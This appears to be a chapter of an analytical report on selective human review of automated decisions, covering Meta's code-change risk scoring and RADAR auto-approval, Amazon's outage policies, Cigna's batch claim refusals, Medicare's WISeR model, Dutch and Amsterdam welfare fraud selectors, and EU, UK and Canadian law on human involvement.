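Review limits output only while a firm insists on it. At the company that ordered the doubling, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, because many received little or no human review. The age of the code seems to have limited output more. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

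Faster review would not bring in more users either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. Review is therefore probably one bottleneck among several. Comparing developers who work alone with those who need a colleague's approval would give a better idea of how much of the constraint is due to review.

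### How Meta scores a code change

Software firms have long dealt with risky periods, such as the Christmas shopping season, by banning all code changes. Meta replaced its ban with a risk score. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe fault for users, referred to below as an outage. The version in use at the time was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that adds up weighted inputs to give a probability. Its inputs included:

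- how much of each file the change rewrites, and whether it creates new files
- how many files it touches, and how many people have edited them
- whether earlier outages involved the same file or folder, and whether the code belongs to a critical service
- how complex the code is, and which programming language it uses
- whether the author created the file, and how many changes they have made before

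A formula like this doesn't account for what the code says, so it might flag a harmless comment because an earlier change to the same file caused an outage. The researchers therefore also trained a language model on the title, test plan and code of past changes. The model was trained to output 1 for changes that had caused an outage and 0 for the rest, and the probability it assigns to 1 is the score.

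Meta sets the threshold according to how much damage an outage would do at the time. It blocks the riskiest 5 per cent of changes at weekends, when few engineers are available to repair faults, and the riskiest 50 per cent in periods such as Black Friday. An intermediate setting blocks 10 per cent. An engineer whose change is blocked can wait until the period ends, revise the change to lower its score or ask a manager for an exception.

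Abreu and colleagues tested both models on 181,052 past changes, of which 305 had caused outages. The last column follows from their figures:

| Changes held back | Outages caught by formula | Outages caught by language model | Changes held back per outage caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

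Holding back changes at random would catch one outage per 594 changes. Holding back the tenth that the language model scores as riskiest does much better. Holding back the next 40 per cent catches one outage per 514 changes, which is only slightly better than chance. The half scored as safest contains only about one outage per 2,600 changes. The score is therefore most useful at the two extremes, for choosing what to examine closely and what to let through.

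"Caught" means only that the model would have held the change back. As with the lender's filter, how many outages a second look would prevent also depends on the reviewers' detection rate.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology firm that also replaced its holiday bans with risk management. Amazon's Prime Video, which needs stable software during live events, has tested a risk score based only on the change itself, so it also works for projects with no history. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), its designers set the threshold to favour recall over precision because they would rather review a harmless change than miss a dangerous one.

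### Letting the safest changes skip human review

Meta later began using the score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change had roughly doubled in length in a year and that each developer was making 51 per cent more changes, which comes to about three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

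Their system, RADAR, puts a change through several checks and sends it to a person if it fails any of them:

1. **Source.** RADAR first establishes who or what wrote the change. Some automated tools make one fixed kind of edit everywhere, and people approve such a tool once instead of checking each edit. An AI agent that follows a standard set of instructions qualifies only if changes made with those instructions have caused no incidents in 60 days and developers have rarely reversed or rejected them.
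2. **Excluded code.** A person must review changes to open-source code and to code that falls under US financial reporting law.
3. **Risk score.** For code written by people, only the safest 5 per cent of changes pass by default. The usual limit for AI agents is the safest 20 per cent, or 50 per cent for instructions with a strong record.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

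Approved changes from automated sources take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Daily limits stop any one set of instructions from flooding the system with changes. When a person wrote the code and it passes the checks, they can release it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also passes stricter checks, the later review can be skipped.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed one-third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

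These comparisons do not show that removing the human reviewer was harmless, because RADAR picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes caused outages at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, with no change in who reviewed them. RADAR selects more strictly than that, so a large gap would appear even if removing human review made no difference or did some harm.

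Adams and colleagues also say that relaxing a threshold from the safest 25 per cent to the safest 50 per cent did not reduce safety. But they give only one reversal rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes, so readers cannot compare the rates before and after the threshold was relaxed. Their claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" cannot be right, because a reduction cannot exceed 100 per cent. They may have meant that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

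Meta could test RADAR properly by auditing a sample of the approved changes. It would also have to consider what developers lose by not reading one another's code. Adams and colleagues think the loss is acceptable for now, because RADAR handles unusually simple changes, but they warn that it may not stay acceptable as RADAR takes on more.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon appeared to be moving towards more human review, after its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. In one of them, customers could not check out for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes.

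Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of a series of incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them. But Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an early version of an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, the reference was deleted before the staff meeting about the document.

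A different measure is better documented. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes an internal document in which senior vice-president Dave Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of Amazon's shop. The policy covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes it as a temporary 90-day measure. This amounts to a risk tier, because the stricter checks depend on which system a change affects. The policy is compatible with Amazon's denial, which concerned rules for engineers who use AI.

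Basing review tiers on the system a change affects also makes more sense than basing them on AI use. Once AI helps write most changes, a rule for AI-assisted code covers nearly everything, and senior engineers are in short supply. Suppose two senior engineers split the approvals for eight junior colleagues, who each produce ten changes a week. At 15 minutes per change, each senior engineer spends ten hours a week on approvals, and 20 hours if output doubles. If only changes to critical systems need senior approval, and these make up a tenth of the total, the doubled output takes each senior engineer two hours a week, or they can spend much longer on each change.

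Three months later another Amazon executive, Amazon Security vice-president Eric Brandwine, argued against relying on repeated approval. He told The Register that people who keep approving agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web reported his remarks in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. His remarks concerned agents' actions, not code review at the shop, so Amazon had not necessarily changed its position. His description fits the decline Anthropic measured in its testers, but he supported it with an analogy to nurses who stop responding to false alarms, not with data from Amazon.

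Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record who it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved that step. This gives people a reason to set up agents carefully, but it does not stop a bad change from reaching customers. To prevent that, Amazon relies on fixed rules against destructive actions and on limits to what each agent may do, which Brandwine says can be tailored to the task.

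## Insurance denials and welfare fraud checks: when the decision goes against a person

A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim usually has to notice the mistake and contest it, whereas a software firm can reverse its own faulty code change. At the American insurer Cigna, a doctor signed every refusal that the claims software proposed, which gave patients little protection if nobody read the file. Officials at the Dutch tax authority did examine families' files, but much of the harm came from being selected for examination.

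### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna handled this for cheap tests and treatments. Its process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", and works like this:

1. Cigna keeps a list of procedures and the diagnoses that it accepts as a reason for each one.
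2. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
3. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs.
4. The medical director signs the refusals in batches. Former employees said the directors did not open patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.
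5. The patient gets a letter, signed by the director, which says the care was not medically necessary.

According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Spending three minutes on each of the 300,000 files would have taken 15,000 hours, the work of more than 40 full-time doctors over the two months.

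Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said that insurers used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill. According to former executives, an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, since a nurse screens the claim before a doctor reviews it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. At $200 each, proper reviews of those claims would have cost $3.6 million, so the refusals would have saved money only if doctors spent almost no time on each.

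Cigna also estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

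Van Terheyden's case shows how a wrong refusal can survive a first appeal, but not how common wrong refusals are. RACmonitor, a trade publication, objected in *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* that ProPublica's report left out which diagnosis his doctor had put on the order. If the doctor had entered the wrong code, the mistake began with the order and the software applied its rule correctly, though a person who opened the file might still have noticed the error.

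### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the report a gross mischaracterisation. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and is used after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The software approves 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and the claims refused through PxDx make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. A doctor whose claim is refused can resubmit it with a corrected code and be paid automatically.

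If the 94 per cent figure also held in the two months that ProPublica examined, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims, and the other 4.7 million were paid without delay. Resubmitting a claim may also correct some mistakes that never appear in the appeal figures. Cigna added that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a refused test. That would protect many patients, but not those who had used a doctor outside the network.

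Cigna's comparison with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, is less convincing. Cigna said Medicare also refuses claims whose diagnosis codes do not fit. ProPublica replied, in effect, that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna's letters did give a medical ground, and the law requires a doctor's judgement for that kind of refusal.

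Cigna also said that PxDx "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning". Cigna (2025) repeated the denial about algorithms in its formal answer to a lawsuit. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although it is very simple and involves no machine learning. The problem comes from how little time the doctor spends, so it would be the same with more advanced software.

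### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) decided which of their legal claims could continue. At that stage a judge must assume that the patients' account is true, so the order does not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim.

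The patients said their insurance plans had promised that a medical director would make the decision. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software to decide. Drozd disagreed. He thought Cigna would break the promise if it left the decision to software, with a doctor who merely "pushes the button". He also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

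Drozd, however, dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. The surviving claims therefore concern how Cigna made its decisions, and the patients can win on these without proving that a particular refusal was wrong.

As far as the evidence showed, three of the six patients' claims had also not gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal produces a special letter and that these three patients had received none, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. People who receive a refusal often cannot tell whether a doctor, a program or a clerk made the decision, which makes it hard to know what to challenge.

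In August 2026 two named patients remained. They and Cigna asked the judge for slightly later deadlines in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under that schedule, the patients would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent everyone in their position, and the two sides would argue over that request until March 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties agreed to find some of them with technology-assisted review, in which software chooses which documents people read.

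### Letting software approve but not refuse

Lawmakers responded to automated refusals by requiring a clinician to decide before anyone refuses a claim. Software may still approve claims by itself. This is a simple form of selective review, in which only the direction of the outcome determines whether a person must review the case.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) took effect in January 2025. According to the California State Senate page of the bill's author, it requires a licensed physician or another provider competent in the clinical issues to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. If the law covered only denials, an insurer could still have its software ask for more documents until the patient gave up, or approve three out of ten therapy sessions.

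A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a broader draft, in which a physician would have supervised every AI-based decision, including approvals. It also mentions a provision, since dropped, that would have given a physician or other provider the final say whenever AI was involved. Requiring a person for approvals too would have slowed the decisions that patients want quickly.

Suppose an insurer's software handles 10,000 claims. It proposes to refuse 600, of which 60 are wrong, and to pay 9,400, of which 188 are wrong. Clinicians who catch 80 per cent of the errors they see would have these results:

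| Arrangement | Claims read | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful payments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads every claim | 10,000 | 12 | 38 |
| Clinician reads refusals only | 600 | 12 | 188 |
| Clinician signs refusals unread | 0 | 60 | 188 |

Reading only the refusals protects patients from wrongful refusal as well as reading every decision would, with 6 per cent of the work. It may protect them better in practice, because one in ten refusals is wrong, compared with about one in 40 of all decisions, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones.

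The rule leaves all 188 wrongful payments in place. One argument for accepting this is that the insurer will look for them anyway because it loses money on them. A refused patient has neither the data nor the staff to look for wrongful refusals, so the law needs to protect only the patient. This argument is weaker when an approval can hurt the person who gets it. An unnecessary operation can harm a patient, and a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, but both are unlikely to complain when they are approved.

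The last row of the table is a bigger problem, because it describes PxDx as the patients and former employees portrayed it. Cigna's software paid matching claims automatically and sent the others to a doctor, so human review already depended on whether the decision might go against the patient. Before SB 1120, California law already allowed only physicians and other competent professionals to refuse claims on medical grounds. The new law mainly adds an explicit ban on leaving the refusal to software and a duty to consider the patient's own clinical history. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds cannot have considered 50 histories, but someone still has to find out how long the doctor took.

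An insurer could therefore record how long each refusal was open on the doctor's screen, which records the doctor opened and how often the doctor overruled the software. None of these measures is enough alone, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and a low rate of overruling may mean the software is good. Planting some wrongful refusals in the queue would test the doctors more directly.

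If doctors do read the files, an insurer loses money by refusing a $135 claim, because each review costs $200. It will probably pay such claims without asking whether the care was needed, and some of that money will go on useless tests. Muney defended PxDx by saying that everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unneeded care. Requiring a real review for every refusal means some waste on small claims but fewer wrongful bills.

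### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare is testing the same division of labour on more expensive treatments. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, set up a six-year model called WISeR ("Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction") in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The model began in six states in January 2026. Under it, CMS hires technology companies to handle prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks whether Medicare will pay before treating the patient. Traditional Medicare had seldom required this.

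According to Healthcare Innovation's *CMMI Model to Test Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2025), the services in the model include skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. It excludes emergencies and services where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk. The companies may use AI, but licensed clinicians must make every recommendation not to pay.

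A wrongful refusal can do more harm here than under PxDx. It comes before the treatment, so the patient may go without it. It can also affect payment for other care. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Medicare will deny or take back payment for associated services if the main one does not qualify.

The companies' pay is the most disputed part. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) offers them a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. CMS has tried to offset this incentive. A question-and-answer sheet on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, says companies get nothing for a refusal that a patient or doctor later overturns on appeal. They must process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense and receive only one payment per patient, and CMS can remove a company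 that is often wrong.

The loss of payment deters wrongful refusals only if people appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. If 5 per cent of patients appeal, as Cigna expected for PxDx, and every appeal against a wrongful refusal succeeds, the company still earns an average of $95 per wrongful refusal. Doctors may contest WISeR decisions far more often, because the treatments are worth more and doctors can resubmit requests before treating anyone. If so, the cost of handling resubmissions may deter the companies more than appeals do.

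In *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025), the American College of Physicians warned of unintended consequences and called for reform focused on transparency and evidence-based care. First-year savings cannot show whether these concerns are justified, because wrongful refusals also save money. To find out whether the clinicians catch wrongful refusals, CMS would need independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

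### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, based on their own estimates of income and hours, and settles the difference later. Parents often estimate wrongly, so the authority needs a way to choose which claims to check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to give each childcare benefit application a risk score between 0 and 1. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for a manual check, but the official did not learn why the score was high. Without knowing which document to look at, an official would find it hard to clear a family quickly.

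Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. To receive the benefit, a foreign parent needs lawful residence, not Dutch nationality, and officials could have checked residence directly. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported in 2021 that low income also raised the score. Low earners get the largest benefits, so their mistakes involve more money. A model designed to detect large overpayments will therefore tend to flag low earners even if they make no more mistakes than anyone else.

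Selection alone was expensive for many families. The authority could stop payments while it investigated, and parents who could not pay for childcare without the benefit might have to give up work. If an official then found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. Parents often owed tens of thousands of euros, and those whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

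A parliamentary committee called its 2020 report on the affair *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state later promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

The risk model was responsible for only part of this. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, including about 300 families in one notorious case in 2014. Families had to repay the full amount because the authority and the courts interpreted the law that way, until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. Under a milder rule, a wrongly selected family might have spent only an afternoon finding receipts. The model selected families who then faced the harsh rule, and it was more likely to select foreign and poorer families.

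### Counting the burden of a check

The cost rule used earlier includes only the reviewer's time. A fraud check can also harm a family that has done nothing wrong, whereas Deming's television maker could test a good circuit without damaging it. If a check costs the office c and causes the person harm valued at b, it is worth making only when p × d × L exceeds c + b, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the detection rate and L is the loss from a wrong payment.

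Suppose a check costs the office €50, officials find 80 per cent of errors, and a wrong claim costs €5,000. If the office counts only its own costs, a check pays for itself when the chance of an error is above 1.25 per cent. If the check also costs the family €400 in interrupted payments and time off work, the break-even chance rises to 11.25 per cent. An office that leaves out the family's costs will check many families for whom the check does more harm than good, and its accounts will not show this.

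Besides choosing families more carefully, an office can lower b. If it keeps paying during the check and asks only for documents it doesn't already hold, the cost to the family might fall to €40. The break-even chance would then be 2.25 per cent, and the office could check many more claims without doing more harm than good.

A high score also has different consequences for different people. A patient whose mammogram gets a high score receives more attention from radiologists, which she probably wants, although a false alarm can be frightening. But a family whose benefit claim gets a high score is suspected of fraud. So when an organisation says it sends risky cases to a person, it matters whether that person's job is to help the applicant or to find grounds for refusing them.

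### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair selector

Amsterdam knew this history when it designed Smart Check, a model for choosing which social assistance applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw followed the project and published the results in 2025. MIT Technology Review's article was titled *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

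The city took more precautions than the tax authority had. It chose a model that shows how much each factor contributes to a score. The model used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients. It hoped to investigate fewer people, treat groups more equally than caseworkers did and still find the applications with problems.

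Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, because other factors can carry the same information. For example, if migrants have moved house more often on average, a model that counts addresses will partly measure migration. The city therefore tested how often the model flagged people in different groups for investigation when nothing was wrong. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western background more often than others, and men more often than women.

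The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that past findings against the over-flagged groups counted for less and findings against others counted for more. This largely removed the gap on the old data, and in 2023 the city tried the model on live applications.

The pilot lasted about three months and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also recommended more investigations than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with something wrong. The city dropped the model in November 2023.

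A pilot of this size cannot measure bias precisely. If the model flags a tenth of 1,600 applications, only about 160 people are left to divide by gender, nationality and whether the flag was justified, so part of the reversal may have been chance. The city could still decide without precise figures, because nothing in the pilot suggested that the model met any of the city's three aims. The case for continuing would have been much stronger if the model had at least halved the number of investigations.

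The test on old data had also shown only that the flags were balanced among people whom officials had investigated before. New applicants can differ from that group in many ways, and a correction that fits one population may be too strong for another. The same caution applies to any risk score that an organisation has tested only on past cases, whether it selects loans, scans or benefit claims.

The council of benefit recipients objected to the project for another reason. Its members doubted that the city should use such a system on people in need at all, even if it flagged people evenly across groups. Equal error rates do not resolve this objection, because a city could harass every group equally. But the objection applies to investigations in general, and those continued after the city dropped the model. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and their choices can also be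 biased, even if nobody tests them for bias.

### How a selector confirms itself

A model trained on past checks has data only on the people somebody chose to check. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B, and 5 per cent of each group's claims are wrong. The office can check 2,000 claims a year. For historical reasons, it checks three times as many from group B as from group A, and its officials find 80 per cent of the errors in the files they open.

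| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims | 500 | 500 |
| Claims checked | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 20 | 60 |
| Errors found per 1,000 claims | 2 | 6 |

If the office trains a model on all 20,000 claims and treats the unchecked ones as correct, group B appears three times as risky. The model then recommends three times as many checks on group B, officials again find three times as many errors there, and the next year's data lead to the same conclusion. If the office instead sends all its checks to the group that appears riskier, it will find 80 errors in group B and none in group A. The evidence against group B will then look even stronger, although the groups are identical.

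The office can avoid this mistake by training the model only on checked claims. The office found errors in 4 per cent of the checked files in both groups, so the difference disappears. But officials who expect to find fraud in group B may search those files harder. If they find 90 per cent of the errors there and 60 per cent in group A, the error rates among checked files are 4.5 per cent for group B and 3 per cent for group A, and group B again looks riskier. The training data also contains nothing about kinds of claim that nobody has ever checked.

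Cigna's appeal figures have a similar weakness. If the company judged PxDx by the refusals that patients contested, it would learn mainly about patients with the time, money and knowledge to appeal. Even Van Terheyden, a doctor, needed seven months. Wrongful refusals would count as correct if patients paid the bill without complaint.

### Checking some cases at random

Random selection breaks the circle because the score doesn't affect which claims are chosen. In the example, the office could use 400 of its 2,000 checks for claims drawn at random, about 200 from each group, and would expect to find about eight errors in each group. That is too few to measure either group's error rate well, but enough for a first comparison. The 95 per cent range for the ratio between the groups' error rates would run from about 0.4 to 2.6, so the office could already doubt that group B is three times as risky.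 After three years of similar results, the range would narrow to about 0.6 to 1.7.

The random checks also give the office a baseline for judging whether the score helps it find errors. If officials find errors in 4 per cent of both the random files and the high-scoring ones, the model does no better than random selection. If they find errors in 4 per cent of the random files and 13 per cent of the high-scoring ones, the score is useful, although the office would still have to check whether it works equally well for both groups of claimants.

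Officials should not know which files came from the random draw. Otherwise they may search the high-scoring files harder and make the score look more accurate than it is. The draw also has to include claims with very low scores, which managers may want to exempt because checking them seems a waste of time.

If 16 per cent of the high-scoring claims are wrong, 400 checks on those claims would find about 51 errors, whereas 400 random checks would find about 16. Random checks would therefore find about 35 fewer errors a year, but they would let the office learn whether its score works and whether it treats people fairly.

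Random checks also fall on people nobody has reason to suspect. This is easier to justify than a biased score, since everyone runs the same risk, but only if the check is mild. An office that stops payments during an investigation would cut off 400 families a year to collect statistics. If it kept paying them until an official found an error, the families would have to produce some documents but could still pay for childcare.

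## How law sets the degree of review

California allows only a clinician to refuse a health insurance claim on medical grounds, a rule that applies to refusals, not approvals. Laws that cover many kinds of automated decision use other criteria. The rules in the EU's data protection law depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision, and the UK now has a looser version of this test. The rules in the EU's AI Act and a Canadian government directive depend on how risky the use of the system is.

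Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job and wants to interview 20 people. Software scores and ranks the applications by how well they fit the job. A recruiter needs six minutes to read an application, or 50 hours for all 500. The employer therefore wants the recruiter to read only the top 50, which would take five hours, and reject the other 450 unread.

### Whether a decision is "solely" automated

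Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

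Article 22 applies only if no person takes a real part in the decision, in which case the organisation needs to qualify for one of the exceptions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that on a literal reading any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the article, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. European regulators had tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidelines under which a token gesture does not count as involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

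In the example, the recruiter decides about the top 50 applicants, but the software in effect rejects the other 450, so the employer needs an exception for those rejections. Consent is a doubtful basis because people who want a job are hardly free to refuse. The contract exception might help a larger employer, since under the 2018 guidelines an automated first sift may be necessary when tens of thousands of people apply. At six minutes each, one recruiter would need more than a year to read 20,000 applications but little more than a week to read 500, so this employer would struggle to make the same argument.

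The UK has kept the test but loosened the rules for decisions that meet it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make most such decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

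A UK employer could therefore reject the 450 applicants without reading their applications if it offered them these safeguards. If 5 per cent of them asked for a human review, which is the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, the recruiter would read about 23 more applications. The recruiter's total reading time would then be just over seven hours instead of 50.

But the applicants who ask for a review may not be the ones the software misjudged. Suppose 40 of the 500 are strong candidates and the software ranks 30 of them in the top 50, missing ten. If requests come at random from the other 450 applicants, the employer will recover only about one missed candidate in every two such hiring rounds. Green makes the same criticism of any right to human review after a decision. Such a right puts the burden on people who may lack the knowledge or means to use it, and it may help them only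 after the harm is done.

### Laws that use risk tiers

The EU's AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk, along with software for credit assessment, education and law enforcement. Under Article 14, suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

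These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets how many outputs a person must examine only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but matches that nobody acts on need no confirmation. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

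Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make decisions or help officials make them. It took effect in 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. A department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions at the two highest levels need specific points where a person can intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". At the two lower levels, the system could decide without direct human involvement. The government has since revised the directive but kept the four levels.

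If the employer were a Canadian federal department and the questionnaire put its hiring software at level III, that wording would require a person to make all 500 final decisions. Level II would not require a person to make any, and no level requires a person to decide only the doubtful cases. A recruiter who spent ten seconds confirming each of the 450 low scores would finish in 75 minutes.

### Which applications a person has to read

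| Law | What triggers human involvement | Can the employer leave 450 applications unread? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision is solely automated | Only under one of three exceptions | Applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision is solely automated | Usually, if applicants get the safeguards | Applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The use is high-risk | Article 14 does not settle this | Applies to recruitment from 2 December 2027 |
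| Canada's directive | The system's impact level (federal departments only) | At levels I and II, but not at III and IV | Applies |

The AI Act treats the applications ranked first and last as equally "high-risk". The employer could comply with Article 14 by having a capable recruiter read all 500 applications, or by giving that recruiter the time and authority to choose which ones to open. An employer in the EU will also have to follow the GDPR, and its Article 22, which concerns individual decisions, will still govern the 450 rejections.

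None of the four laws specifies how large an audit sample of unread applications should be. If the recruiter also read a random 50 of the 450, which would take five more hours, there would be a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten strong candidates that the software had ranked too low. Finding one would alert the employer to the problem with the ranking, but about nine of the ten would still be unread.

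California's approach, which requires a person to be involved in every refusal, would save little work in hiring. An employer that interviews 20 of 500 applicants turns down 96 per cent of them, whereas the software in the earlier insurance example proposed to refuse 6 per cent of claims.

### What the UK regulator found among employers

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes what it found when it looked at employers' use of automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making decisions alone, because managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

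In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on the green ones, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager made them.

One hiring round can therefore include both kinds of decision. A manager weighs the successful candidate's answers, while a rejected candidate gets only a score. The result is unplanned selective review that leaves out the people with the most reason to want it. Managers have a motive to work this way, since a bad hire costs the employer money, while a wrong rejection mostly harms the applicant.

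The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. Having specialists help design the scoring does not count as involvement, because they do that work before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular candidate.

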